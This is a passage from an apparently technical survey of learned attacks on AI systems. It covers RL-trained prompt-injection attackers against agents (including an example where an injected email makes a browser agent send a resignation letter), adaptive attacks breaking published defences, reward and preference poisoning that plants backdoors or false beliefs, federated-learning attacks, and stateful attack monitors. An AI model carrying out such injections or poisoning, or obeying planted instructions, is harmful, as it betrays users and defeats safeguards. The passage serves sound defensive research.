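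More generally, if k of the K attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of $\sqrt{(K-k)/k}$ and each failure has an advantage of $-\sqrt{k/(K-k)}$, so GRPO gives the most weight to attempts with the rarer outcome. With four successes in eight attempts, the advantages are +1 and −1. With seven successes, they are about +0.38 for each success and −2.65 for the one failure.

The policy then changes to maximise

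$$\mathbb{E}_i\Big[\min\big(\rho_i\hat A_i,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,1-\kappa,1+\kappa)\,\hat A_i\big)\Big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\Vert\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The first term is PPO's clipped quantity applied to whole texts, and κ sets the clipping margin. The last term, weighted by β, penalizes moving away from the original language model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Without this penalty, a policy could more easily drift into strange text that happens to score well.

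If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean and the attacker learns nothing from the group. This happens often against a strong target. All eight fail 92% of the time when one attempt in 100 works, and 99% of the time when one in 1,000 works.

### AutoInject

Chen and colleagues built their attacker, AutoInject, to learn from groups in which everything fails. It keeps the best text it has found so far and asks a separate *feedback model*, GPT-4o-mini, whether each new text looks more likely to succeed than that one. The feedback model reasons about the pair and then answers 1 or 0. AutoInject takes the probability of a 1 as a score between 0 and 1. The full reward is

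$$R=\alpha\,r^{\text{sec}}+\beta\,r^{\text{util}}+\gamma\,r^{\text{pref}}$$

where $r^{\text{sec}}$ records whether the agent carried out the planted task, $r^{\text{util}}$ whether it also finished the user's task, and $r^{\text{pref}}$ is the comparison score. The weights are α, β and γ, and this β is unrelated to the one in the penalty above. The user's task is in the reward because a victim is less likely to notice an attack if the agent also does what it was asked.

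Suppose eight texts all fail, and the feedback model gives seven of them 0.5 and the other 0.6. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so this small difference produces the same advantages as in the earlier example, 2.65 and −0.38, and the policy changes as much as it would after a real success. The attacker can therefore learn from groups in which every text fails, but it also learns just as strongly from the feedback model's mistakes. The comparison score is one model's judgement of two texts and contains no new information about how the target behaves.

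The policy is tiny by current standards, with 1.5 billion parameters, and gets at most 260 queries for each pairing of a user's task with an attacker's goal. On the full AgentDojo benchmark of 949 pairings, AutoInject succeeded 58.0% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash, while the best of six hand-written templates succeeded 23.6% of the time. The figures against GPT-5-nano were 11.5% and 1.6%. The templates are fixed texts, while AutoInject could make repeated attempts, so some of the gap comes from the number of attempts rather than from what the policy learned.

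Chen and colleagues removed parts of the system to find out how much the learning contributed. The results below are for AgentDojo's banking tasks.

| Version of AutoInject | ASR against GPT-4.1-nano | ASR against GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 97.7% | 36.6% |
| Training, no feedback model | 95.1% | 25.0% |
| Feedback model, no training | 88.3% | 19.4% |
| Neither | 90.5% | 17.4% |

Against the weaker target, an untrained model that kept writing injections succeeded nine times in ten, and the rest of the system added seven points. As in the classifier results, most of the success came from trying things and keeping what worked. Against GPT-5-nano, though, the complete system succeeded twice as often as the untrained model. The feedback model added 2 points by itself and nearly 12 when the policy could train on its scores.

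The comparison with evolutionary search follows the same pattern. Chen and colleagues wrote their own version of Nasr and colleagues' search attack, whose code was not public. It roughly matched AutoInject against two small open models (40.0% versus 42.5% on one, 35.0% each on the other). On the banking tasks with GPT-5-nano as the target, search succeeded 13.9% of the time and AutoInject 36.6%. Training seems to be worth the effort mainly when attacks rarely succeed, provided the attacker has some substitute for the missing reward.

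Agents also appeared to complete more of their users' tasks when AutoInject attacked them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 75.0% of these tasks without an attack and 98.5% under attack. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the reward for finishing the user's task. Another likely reason is that the attacker can run each case many times and stops when both the user's task and its own succeed, which gives the agent more chances to complete the user's task.

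AutoInject trains a new policy for each pairing, as Krone and colleagues' attack does for each picture, so only the text it produces can carry over to other models. The team tried texts trained on GPT-5-nano on other models and compared the results with RL-Hammer, an attack that trains one reusable policy. With the attacker's goal held fixed, AutoInject's texts worked 45.0% of the time on GPT-4o-mini, and RL-Hammer's worked 22.9% of the time. Neither attack exceeded 8% on three other models. When the goals and settings varied too, AutoInject's texts succeeded 55.8% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 1.7% on the same model in the fixed-goal test. The varied test contained only eight pairings, so these rates may reflect the choice of cases more than transfer in general. The agent also finished just 6.7% of users' tasks in that test, which a user would probably notice.

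Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently asked for clarification before acting, which AgentDojo could not handle because it is designed for agents that act at once. Based on this result, Chen and colleagues think that training agents to seek confirmation for sensitive actions may protect them from injection.

### OpenAI's attacker for the Atlas browser

A developer attacking its own product can get much better feedback than any outsider. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) describes an attacker trained to find injections against the Atlas browser's agent, which reads web pages, clicks and types for the user.

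The attacker is a frontier language model. While reasoning about an attack, it can send a draft injection to a simulator, which simulates the browser agent's response and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker checks where the agent hesitated or complied, then revises the draft and tests it again, repeating this several times before choosing a final version. Reinforcement learning then trains the attacker on its successes and failures.

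The record addresses sparse rewards differently from AutoInject's comparisons. A draft that fails at step 30 of a long task earns the same zero as one that the agent ignored from the start, but the attacker can tell them apart by their records. OpenAI's attacker also sees the agent's full reasoning, which outside users cannot, and OpenAI expects this to help it find weaknesses before others do.

OpenAI says it chose reinforcement learning because the method can handle late and infrequent rewards, lets the attacker improve as the underlying models do, and can turn more computing power into more attacks. Earlier automated attackers mostly got agents to output a phrase or make one unwanted tool call. OpenAI's attacker led the agent through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps. In OpenAI's demonstration, a planted email waits in the user's inbox. When the user later asks for an out-of-office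 reply, the agent reads the email and sends the user's chief executive a resignation letter.

According to OpenAI, the attacker also found strategies that had not appeared in its human red teaming or in outside reports. Nasr and colleagues saw no completely new strategies from their search attack. The difference could be due to training, better feedback, or different standards for what counts as new. OpenAI published neither the strategies nor any success rates. Its account is good evidence that a learned attack can direct long sequences of actions, but it doesn't show how often this happens. OpenAI uses the discoveries to retrain the agent.

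### Why tests with fixed attacks mislead

Most developers of defences have lacked OpenAI's resources and access. Nasr and colleagues studied 12 defences and argued that developers should not rely on fixed lists of attacks instead. They chose an attack for each defence from four families: gradient methods, reinforcement learning, search and human effort. The table gives the highest success rate they reported for automated attacks on each defence.

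| How the defence works | Defence | Attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds instructions to the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Search | Above 95% |
| | RPO | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
| Trains the model on known attacks | Circuit Breakers | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| | StruQ | Reinforcement learning | Every case tested |
| | Meta-SecAlign | Search | 96% |
| Filters text with a detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Search | 90% or more |
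| | PIGuard | Search | 71% |
| Relies on a secret the attacker lacks | Data Sentinel | Reinforcement learning | Above 80% |
| | MELON | Search | 95% |

The figure for Data Sentinel is the target's accuracy on the attacker's task, which was about as high as with no defence. MELON runs the agent twice, the second time with a hidden substitute for the user's request, and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions both times. Search succeeded against MELON 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know this design and 95% when the attacker did, so secrecy gave some protection, but not much.

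Many successful injections read like ordinary workplace text, a problem that training the detectors on more data may not solve. A filter strict enough to catch these injections would also block much legitimate material, and the detectors already raised more false alarms than the other defences.

AgentDojo's standard attack text succeeded 0% of the time against GPT-5 Mini, both with no defence and with each of seven defences. Search succeeded 47% to 81% of the time, with median queries per success ranging from 38 to 110. Anyone relying on the fixed test would have wrongly concluded that the model was already safe and that all seven defences were equally good.

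Nasr and colleagues trace such failures to overfitting. Developers often design or train a defence on examples of attacks and hope that it will generalise to new ones, but attackers deliberately look for attacks that the examples don't cover. The team concludes that no experiment can prove a defence robust, and that the most a developer can do is try hard to break it and fail.

In a later test, the research institute AI4I (2026) found a similar gap when it ran automated jailbreak attacks on two newer models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. Fixed disguises such as ciphers and role-play succeeded at most 0.2% of the time in about 50,000 attempts on each model. Nearly all the confirmed jailbreaks came from attackers that rewrote their prompt after a refusal. These attackers usually succeeded within one or two rewrites, and further rewriting helped little.

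#### People against programs

Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Entrants wrote injections for AgentDojo scenarios and watched how the agent reasoned and acted in response. They broke all 40 challenges.

At least one person succeeded on each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attack tried, while search succeeded on 69% of them with up to 800 queries. This comparison favours the people, because hundreds of them could attempt a scenario independently and search had only one run. Of the three participants who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded on 75%, and search did better than the other two. By October 2025, an automated attacker was roughly as effective as a committed individual and less effective than a large group.

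#### What the study leaves open

The study assumes an attacker with plenty of computing power, because it tested whether the defences could be broken, not how much computing power that would take. A defence that makes attacks need ten times as much could be worth having and still do badly in this test. The attackers also had generous feedback. Search received the detectors' confidence scores and could read the target's full output. Chen and colleagues point out that someone who plants text in a web page would not normally see that full output.

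The rates are also not comparable across defences, because the team tested each defence on the benchmark from its original paper. The rates also don't show that reinforcement learning beats search, because the team used reinforcement learning on only four of the 12 defences and did not run search on those four. The team left out systems that fix an agent's plan before it reads any untrusted material, because injections could not have worked against them in most of the chosen scenarios.

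### How current models fare

Some developers now report results from adaptive attackers in their *system cards*, the documents they publish with a new model. The most detailed is Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. It reports tests with Shade, an attacker that the security company Gray Swan builds using search, reinforcement learning and human insight. Gray Swan trained Shade on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged against the new models, with 200 attempts at each of the same scenarios. It later trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks.

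In the table, each percentage is the share of all attempts that succeeded. The number in brackets is how many of the 40 scenarios the attacker broke at least once. All the models used extended thinking. *Probes* are detectors that check what an agent has read before it acts.

| Model | First Shade attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% (31) | 56.87% (38) | 12.80% (36) |
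| Fable 5 | 9.70% (31) | 86.87% (40) | 34.09% (39) |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% (27) | 90.93% (40) | 18.21% (40) |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.30% (7) | 19.47% (36) | 15.76% (35) |

Opus 5 was the same model in the first two columns, but the attack success rate against it rose from under 3% to over 90%. The order of the models also changed. Opus 5 was over three times as resistant as Fable 5.1 to the first attacker but much less resistant than Fable 5.1 to the stronger one. A low success rate for one learned attacker may therefore reflect that attacker's limits as much as the model's resistance, even when the attacker is a serious one.

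Anthropic calls the stronger test highly permissive. The attacker trained on the same scenarios it was scored on, whereas a real attacker would not know the deployment in advance and would risk detection with every attempt. These are fair reasons not to treat 90% as a forecast. But the first attacker also trained on the test scenarios, so that advantage can't explain the difference between the columns.

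Fable 5.1's own figures are hard to interpret because a classifier decided which requests it answered. When the classifier suspects that a request involves cybersecurity, Anthropic's system passes it to an older model, Opus 4.8. In the stronger test, about 64% of requests went to Opus 4.8, and these accounted for every successful attack, which implies that attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded roughly 89% of the time. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered led to a successful attack. That is encouraging, but the classifier may have removed the most dangerous requests.

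The probes cut the share of successful attempts against Fable 5.1 by more than three quarters but fully protected only two more scenarios. They would therefore help a lot against an attacker who gets one attempt but very little against one who gets 200.

Agents have resisted attacks better on other kinds of task. When agents operated a computer through its graphical interface, Shade succeeded against Fable 5.1 in two of 2,800 attempts across 14 scenarios. Seven months earlier, the pattern was reversed. VentureBeat reported from the February 2026 system card that Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a coding environment, while attacks through the graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% within 200. The models and probably the attackers differed, so this doesn't show that coding agents have become less safe, but it suggests caution about calling any one kind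 of task secure. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that no attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, but Shade later broke the same model in all 40 coding scenarios.

Most figures that cover several developers come from a fixed benchmark, also by Gray Swan, that replays attacks people wrote in public competitions. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the July results. Within 15 attempts, an attacker succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 16.5% against Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. By September, Gray Swan had added new scenarios and attacks, and Opus 5's rate had risen to 4.8%, while Fable 5.1's was 1.0%. Among other developers' models, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest rate, at 9.2%, and most of the others fell between 24% and 53%.

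These numbers support the claim that Claude models resist known injections better than their rivals. They don't show how the rivals would do against an attacker like Shade, and the developers' own documents have been little help. VentureBeat found in March 2026 that the cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 gave no comparable rates by type of task and number of attempts. For a more recent OpenAI model, the closest evidence is Yin and colleagues' attack on GPT-6-Luna, which succeeded in nearly half of cases. Anthropic's detailed figures don't cover its newest model either, since *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a successor to Fable 5.1 in November.

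## What if the target is itself still learning from rewards?

The targets discussed so far stayed fixed while the attacker learned. A system that is still learning from rewards has another weakness, because anyone who can alter the rewards can change what it learns. Recommendation systems, for example, often treat clicks or purchases as rewards, so any user can influence the rewards by clicking. *Reinforcement Learning for Feedback-Enabled Cyber Resilience* (Huang, Huang and Zhu, 2021) lists three signals that an attacker can falsify: the learner's rewards (known as reward poisoning), its observations and its action commands.

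In the standard model, the environment produces a reward $r_t$ at each step, the attacker changes it to $r_t+\delta_t$, and the learner sees only the altered reward. The attacker chooses each $\delta_t$ to steer the learner towards a target policy.

### A two-action example

Suppose a learner repeatedly chooses between action A, with a true reward of 1, and action B, with a true reward of 0.8. The attacker wants it to choose B and can shift each reward by at most Δ. The attacker's best option is to report 1 − Δ for A and 0.8 + Δ for B, so B looks better only if

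$$0.8+\Delta>1-\Delta,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad 2\Delta>0.2$$

With Δ = 0.08, the reported rewards are 0.92 for A and 0.88 for B, so A still looks better however long the attack lasts. With Δ = 0.12, they are 0.88 for A and 0.92 for B, and the learner eventually settles on B.

This example is simpler than most real problems, in which an action also determines which situations the learner meets next. In those problems, an attacker can make an action look good or bad by altering rewards that come many steps later.

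### When poisoning is impossible and when it works

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how large Δ must be in this more general case. Their target uses Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a), each predicting the total discounted reward from taking action a in state s. After each step the learner updates one entry:

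$$Q(s_t,a_t)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s_t,a_t)+\alpha\big(r_t+\delta_t+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s_{t+1},a')\big)$$

Here α is the learning rate and γ is the discount factor. The learner usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but with probability ε it picks one at random. The attacker knows the environment and sees the whole table at every step. Zhang and colleagues call an attack feasible if, on average, the table differs from the target policy on only a finite number of steps, so that it eventually matches the policy permanently.

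The safety threshold comes from a limit on how far the estimates can drift. Adding Δ to every reward raises an estimate by Δ + γΔ + γ²Δ + …, which sums to Δ/(1 − γ). The attacker can therefore close the gap between two actions by at most 2Δ/(1 − γ). Let Q* be the correct table and let $g_{\min}$ be the smallest gap, over all states, between the best action and the second best. If

$$\Delta<\Delta_1=\frac{1-\gamma}{2}\,g_{\min}$$

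then no attack can stop the learner from eventually finding the best policy. A second threshold, Δ₂, replaces $g_{\min}$ with the largest gap between the best action and the best one that the attacker would accept. Below Δ₂ the attacker cannot enforce the full target policy, although the learner may not settle on the best policy either.

For the upper threshold, Zhang and colleagues construct an attack that raises the value of every action the attacker wants by Δ/(1 + γ) and lowers the value of the alternatives by the same amount. No single reward has to change by more than Δ to produce these values. If $g^{\dagger}$ is the largest gap the attacker has to reverse, the attack is feasible whenever

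$$\Delta>\Delta_3=\frac{1+\gamma}{2}\,g^{\dagger}$$

In the two-action example, γ is 0 and both thresholds are 0.1, half the gap of 0.2. If the same choice recurs forever and γ is 0.9, the gap is still 0.2, but the thresholds move apart to 0.01 and 0.19. The theorems don't establish what happens between them. In this case, a fixed distortion still works above 0.1, so the upper threshold is higher than necessary.

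The safety theorem also requires the learner to keep trying every action in every state, with a learning rate that shrinks over time. A system that must keep up with changing users may use a learning rate that never shrinks, in which case the theorem would not cover it.

### Poisoning that follows the learner

*Non-adaptive* poisoning depends only on the current step, so the learner in effect faces an environment with different rewards. *Adaptive* poisoning also depends on what the learner has learned so far.

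Zhang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a row of five positions. The goal at the right-hand end gives a reward of 1, and every move carries a penalty of 0.1. The attacker wants the learner to move right everywhere except at the far left, where it should walk into the wall. Under non-adaptive poisoning, the learner soon learns to move right, which keeps it away from the far left, the one position where it hasn't yet learned what the attacker wants. It gets there only through a run of random moves. With ε at 0.1, it moves left 5% of the time and right 95% of the time, so the expected wait grows exponentially with the number of positions, by a factor of about 0.95/0.05 = 19 for each one added.

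The Fast Adaptive Attack instead guides the learner to each target state in turn, beginning with the one farthest from the learner's starting point. It rewards moves towards that state until the learner arrives, teaches it the action the attacker wants there, and then goes on to the next target state without undoing the first lesson. In grid-like environments, the number of steps needed is at most polynomial in the number of states, provided the attacker targets only a few of them. Each additional target state multiplies part of the bound by the number of actions divided by ε, which is a factor of 20 with two actions and ε at 0.1.

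The adaptive attack also needs larger changes to the rewards. Suppose the learner in the two-action example has correct estimates of 1 and 0.8, and has just chosen A. With a learning rate of 0.9, a single change of −0.23 to the reward cuts the estimate for A to 0.793, and the learner switches to B. With a learning rate of 0.1, the attacker would have to cut the reward by more than 2 to cause the same switch.

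| Limit on each change in the five-position example | What holds |
|---|---|
| Below 0.0069 | The learner eventually finds the best policy |
| Above 0.132 | The non-adaptive attack is feasible |
| Above 1 | The fast adaptive attack works at full strength |

The non-adaptive attack took an average of 9,430 steps to impose the target policy with Δ at 0.2, while the adaptive attack took 30 with Δ at 1. Some of that difference comes from the larger changes allowed, and with Δ at 0.1 the best adaptive attacks were no faster than non-adaptive ones. A fairer test used the same high limit of 2 for both kinds of attack, in rows of three to twelve positions. As the rows got longer, the time needed grew roughly exponentially for the best non-adaptive attack but only linearly for the adaptive ones. The theory gives an exponential upper limit on the time one non-adaptive attack needs. The rows are a case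 where the time does grow that fast, but the theory does not show that non-adaptive attacks are exponentially slow in every environment.

Every attack the team tried at Δ = 0.1 succeeded, even though 0.1 is below the upper threshold of 0.132. The true boundary in this example therefore lies between 0.0069 and 0.1, and a designer who wants certainty can rely only on the lower figure.

An attacker can also learn how to poison. Zhang and colleagues treated the attack as a reinforcement-learning problem, with the learner's table as part of the state and δ as the action. They rewarded the attacker for bringing the table closer to the target, to avoid sparse rewards. But an attacker trained from scratch never imposed all the target actions in any of four tests, probably because it rarely reached some of the states that mattered. Training worked much better when it started from the Fast Adaptive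 Attack. In one 10 × 10 grid, this cut the time the attack needed from about 1,000 steps to about 500. The training ran for 5,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each, so the attacker needs a copy of the learner to practise on.

Some attackers only want the learner to do badly. *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS* (2026) models an attacker that watches a wireless-network controller and reverses or shrinks its rewards whenever the controller is doing well, so the controller learns to treat useful actions as harmful.

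### Some environments resist by themselves

A limit on the size of each change does little to describe an attacker who can make large changes but wants to make few of them. Suppose the attacker in the two-action example leaves B's reward unchanged and reports 0.7 whenever the learner chooses A. Each intervention changes the reward by 0.3, but the learner soon prefers B, so the attacker then has to act only when the learner tries A again.

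*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact test for whether this strategy can work against learners that predict rewards as a linear function of known features. The test is whether there are false rewards that leave the target actions' own rewards unchanged but still make those actions strictly the best. If such rewards exist, the attacker can steer any learner whose average loss shrinks towards zero, and the total change needed becomes negligible relative to the number of episodes. If they don't exist, a successful attack must keep altering rewards at a steady rate, even against a standard learner with no defences. Zhang and colleagues' upper threshold is a special case of this result.

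Resistance comes from the way the features link the predicted rewards of different actions. For example, a learner might choose among a small, a medium and a large dose, and assume that the benefit changes linearly with the dose. The medium dose's predicted benefit then always lies between the other two, so no false rewards can make it look strictly best.

The test also predicted results on three simulated control tasks, such as making a robot run backwards. Attacks achieved their goal in 97% to 100% of the environments it classed as vulnerable and failed in 88% to 93% of those it classed as robust. The test was wrong more often when it classed an environment as robust, which is the more dangerous error. The environments were linear approximations that a neural network had learned, and the same task could be classed as vulnerable in one run and robust in another. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues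 therefore offer no guarantee for the original tasks.

### What a defender has to know

The simplest defence is *clipping*, which replaces any reward outside a trusted range with the nearest value inside it. If the range is 0 to 1 for both actions in the example, clipping doesn't stop the attack, because the attacker can report 0 for A and 1 for B. Clipping would work if the defender knew that A's reward is always at least 0.95 and B's at most 0.85, but the defender would then already know which action is better. Clipping is more useful against attacks that need very large changes, such as the fast adaptive attack. Zhang and colleagues suggest designing rewards so that the best action's reward is much higher than the others', which raises the safety threshold. This works only if the designer knows roughly which actions are best and the attacker's limit doesn't grow along with the rewards.

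Other defences change the learner so that its losses grow slowly with the total amount of corruption, C. Loss is usually measured as *regret*, the reward that the learner misses by not following the best policy from the start. *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (2019) gives a bound on regret after T episodes with terms that grow like C√T and C². *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Dann and Zimmert, 2021) reduced this to roughly √T + C for problems with finitely many states. With a million episodes and C = 1,000, and ignoring constants, the earlier bound is about 2 million and the later one about 2,000. If an episode is worth at most 1, regret cannot exceed a million, so the earlier bound is uninformative.

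Wei and colleagues' learner doesn't need to know C, the amount of corruption, in advance. When C is unknown, the method in *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption* (2024) requires the defender to set a tolerance threshold, and its guarantee holds only while the actual corruption stays below that threshold. A higher threshold covers more attacks but weakens the guarantee. The paper also proves that some loss proportional to C is unavoidable in its setting.

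These guarantees seem to conflict with Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues' finding that a little corruption can steer any good learner in a vulnerable environment, probably because the two literatures use different measures of corruption. The budget in these guarantees usually includes the change an attacker has prepared for every action, even actions the learner doesn't take. An attacker who is ready to punish A in every round keeps using up the budget after the learner has stopped choosing A. So a learner with a corruption budget is better suited to a brief compromise than to an attacker with permanent control of the rewards.

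#### Working backwards from the poisoned rewards

In *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021) assume that the attacker changes the rewards as little as possible while making the target policy best by a chosen margin. Such an attack leaves a trace, because the alternative policies that the attacker had to make look worse end up exactly that margin below the target policy.

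In the two-action example, an attacker who wants B to lead by 0.1 makes the smallest total change by reporting 0.85 for A and 0.95 for B. A defender who knows the margin sees a gap of exactly 0.1 and infers that the true rewards could be 0.85 + x and 0.95 − x, for any x of zero or more. If the defender chooses A with probability p, the expected true reward is

$$0.95-0.1p+x(2p-1)$$

If p is below one half, a large x makes this arbitrarily bad. Choosing p = 0.5 gives the best worst case, a guaranteed 0.90. With the real rewards of 1 and 0.8, the defender earns 0.90, halfway between the 0.80 an undefended learner earns and the ideal of 1.

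The defender rarely knows the margin and has to assume an upper limit on it. If that limit is 0.05, the defender doesn't treat the observed gap of 0.1 as a sign of attack and adopts the attacker's policy. If the limit is 0.2 and the rewards are unaltered, the defender still chooses by coin toss and earns 0.90 instead of 0.95. In tests on two small environments with 9 and 18 states, the defence did better than the undefended learner whenever the assumed limit was at least as large as the real margin.

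An attacker who knows about the defence can choose a larger margin, though this requires bigger changes to the rewards. The defender also needs to know how actions lead from one state to another, and random noise added after the attack can hide the exact gaps the method looks for. Banihashem and colleagues also prove that, in some environments, the defence's worst-case performance can be worse than that of the attacker's policy. The method is best seen as protection against an attacker who changes the rewards as little as possible and isn't expecting the defence.

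### Poisoning human feedback

Developers train language models partly on people's judgements of their answers, so a false judgement can have the same effect as a false reward. *SAFER* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which poisoning 0.5% of the preference data was enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger sets off. It also cites experiments that manipulated models by flipping 0.3% of the labels.

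Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, tested an attacker who can only send prompts and upvote or downvote the answers. The attacker prompts the model so that it sometimes gives a false answer, then upvotes that answer and downvotes the true one. The developer later trains the model on these votes along with other users' votes. The team simulated this with Zephyr-7B, a small open model, and 2,000 training examples, of which 10% were poisoned. Before this training, the model chose a false statement about an invented animal over a true one 5% of the time. Afterwards, it did so 51% to 65% of the time, depending on the version of the attack.

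The number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. With 100 false-news examples among 10,000 honest ones, the model chose the false headline 73% of the time, up from 34% before poisoning. Hillel and colleagues suggest that honest feedback on other subjects does little to cancel consistent poisoned feedback on one subject.

The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. With half of 10,000 examples poisoned, the false claims about the invented animal appeared in only 16% of its answers. Insecure programming habits appeared in 60% of open-ended coding answers, perhaps because the model could already produce the insecure pattern and training only had to make it more likely. These results came from a training method that uses individual votes. With Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of answers, the reported effects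 were only 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open-ended ones. The experiments left out the filtering that a commercial developer might apply, so they show that ordinary votes can change the claims a model generates, but not how easily someone could do this to a major product.

#### How many labels must an attacker flip?

Theory gives a less alarming picture for an attacker who wants to control the whole policy. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, studied an attacker who reverses labels in a DPO dataset, so that the answer a person rejected appears as the preferred one. For a simplified class of models, they showed that each flip shifts the training gradient by a fixed vector, whatever the model's current parameters. The attacker needs a set of flips whose vectors add up to $-g^{\dagger}$, where $g^{\dagger}$ is the gradient of the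 honest data at the policy the attacker wants. Each vector has a length of at most 2β, where β is a setting of DPO, so

$$\text{number of flips}\;\ge\;\frac{\lVert g^{\dagger}\rVert}{2\beta}$$

If $\lVert g^{\dagger}\rVert$ is 20 and β is 0.1, no attack with fewer than 100 flips can produce exactly the target policy. This bound certifies safety in much the same way as Zhang and colleagues' lower threshold. An attack with 100 or more flips isn't guaranteed to succeed, because the available vectors may not add up to the right total, and finding the best set is computationally hard in general.

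The gradient is a sum over the dataset, so doubling the amount of similar honest data roughly doubles the number of flips required. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) analysed attackers who add new pairs instead, and Yang and colleagues report that the number needed also grows in proportion to the dataset. This is compatible with Hillel and colleagues' finding that absolute numbers matter, because their attacker wanted to change one claim that almost none of the honest data addressed. More honest feedback probably protects the subjects it covers but does little for obscure ones.

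#### Attackers who watch each update

If a developer retrains regularly, attackers can see the result and adjust their next votes. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, calculate upper limits on the long-run damage from an attacker who sees every update and chooses each poisoned example accordingly. They assume that each new example is poisoned with a fixed probability and that the attacker must choose poisoned examples from a known set.

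The two-action example shows why these assumptions help. Suppose rewards must lie between 0 and 1, and a share q of them comes from attackers, who always report 0 for A and 1 for B. A's average falls to 1 − q and B's rises to 0.8 + 0.2q, so B overtakes A only if q exceeds one sixth. Clipping rewards to this range therefore helps protect a learner that averages over many people, although it offered no protection when the attacker controlled every reward.

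Bose and colleagues use their limits to choose a learner's settings, giving up some accuracy on honest data to reduce the damage from an attack. So far they can compute the limits only for estimating averages and for simple linear classifiers, which are far less complex than a language model. They also assume that the attacker controls a fixed share of the data, which is a strong assumption for public feedback because one person can vote hundreds of times or open many accounts. A developer who wants to rely on that assumption would have to limit how much each person can contribute.

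### Learned attacks on federated learning

In *federated learning*, many parties train one model together without sharing their data. A server sends out the current model, each party improves it on its own data, and the server combines the updates they send back. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) explains that this creates new ways to attack the model during training, because it depends on many unreliable devices whose data nobody can inspect. The strongest attackers learn from rewards, although the shared model itself usually learns from labelled examples.

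Li, Sun and Zheng (2022), in *Learning to Attack Federated Learning*, designed an attacker that joins the training and tries to make the shared model worse. It first uses the server's successive models to estimate what the other parties' data look like. It then builds a simulator of the whole system from that estimate and trains an attack policy there by reinforcement learning. The server therefore cannot see most of the trial and error, as is also the case when an attacker practises on a surrogate classifier.

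Servers often use *robust aggregation*, which limits the influence of unusual updates, for instance by taking a median instead of an average. Li and colleagues' attacker did significantly more damage than earlier poisoning attacks and remained strong when the server used a robust rule. They attribute the danger to planning ahead, because a policy that maximises reward over many rounds can send updates that do little harm now but make later ones more effective. A rule that examines each round separately cannot detect the plan. *Learning to Backdoor Federated Learning* uses the same approach to plant backdoors, which leave the model's ordinary performance intact. It finds that existing defences applied during and after training are insufficient against a trained attacker.

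*A First Order Meta Stackelberg Method for Robust Federated Learning* (2023) applies the same technique to defence. In a Stackelberg game, one player commits to a strategy and the other responds to it. Here the defender moves first and trains against simulated attackers that use reinforcement learning to find their best response. Learning to control every detail of the defence would involve too many choices, so the defender combines several simple existing defences and learns only their settings. The model also allows for uncertainty about which kind of attack is under way.

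This defence is useful because a system that can withstand learned attacks may also withstand weaker ones. That depends on the simulated attackers being at least as strong as the real ones, and Anthropic's tests with Shade showed that a model can look resistant until a stronger attacker tries it. The defender's simulator also has to resemble the real system, including the data that federated learning deliberately hides from the defender.

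## How does a monitor recognise an attack in progress?

Honest users rarely send a long series of nearly identical pictures, so a stateful monitor can treat such a series as a sign of attack. Using ImageNet photographs, Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) found in *Blacklight* that consecutive pictures in an attack were on average 20 to 380 times closer together than two photographs chosen at random.

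Most stateful monitors work in the same four steps. The monitor turns each query into a compact representation, compares it with those of stored queries, and checks whether the similarity passes a threshold. If it does, the service can refuse to answer, ban the account, slow its queries, or return misleading answers.

### The first stateful monitor

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, built the first monitor of this kind for attacks on image classifiers. Its encoder, a small neural network, reduces each picture to 256 numbers. They trained it on pairs of pictures to minimise

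$$\lVert e_i-e_p\rVert^2+\max\big(0,\;m^2-\lVert e_j-e_n\rVert^2\big)$$

where each e is the encoder's output for one picture. The first term pulls together a picture and a slightly rotated, shifted or brightened copy of it. The second pushes two unrelated pictures apart until they are at least a distance m from each other. Comparing the raw pixels would be simpler but less reliable, because a small rotation or shift barely changes how a picture looks but can change its pixel values a great deal.

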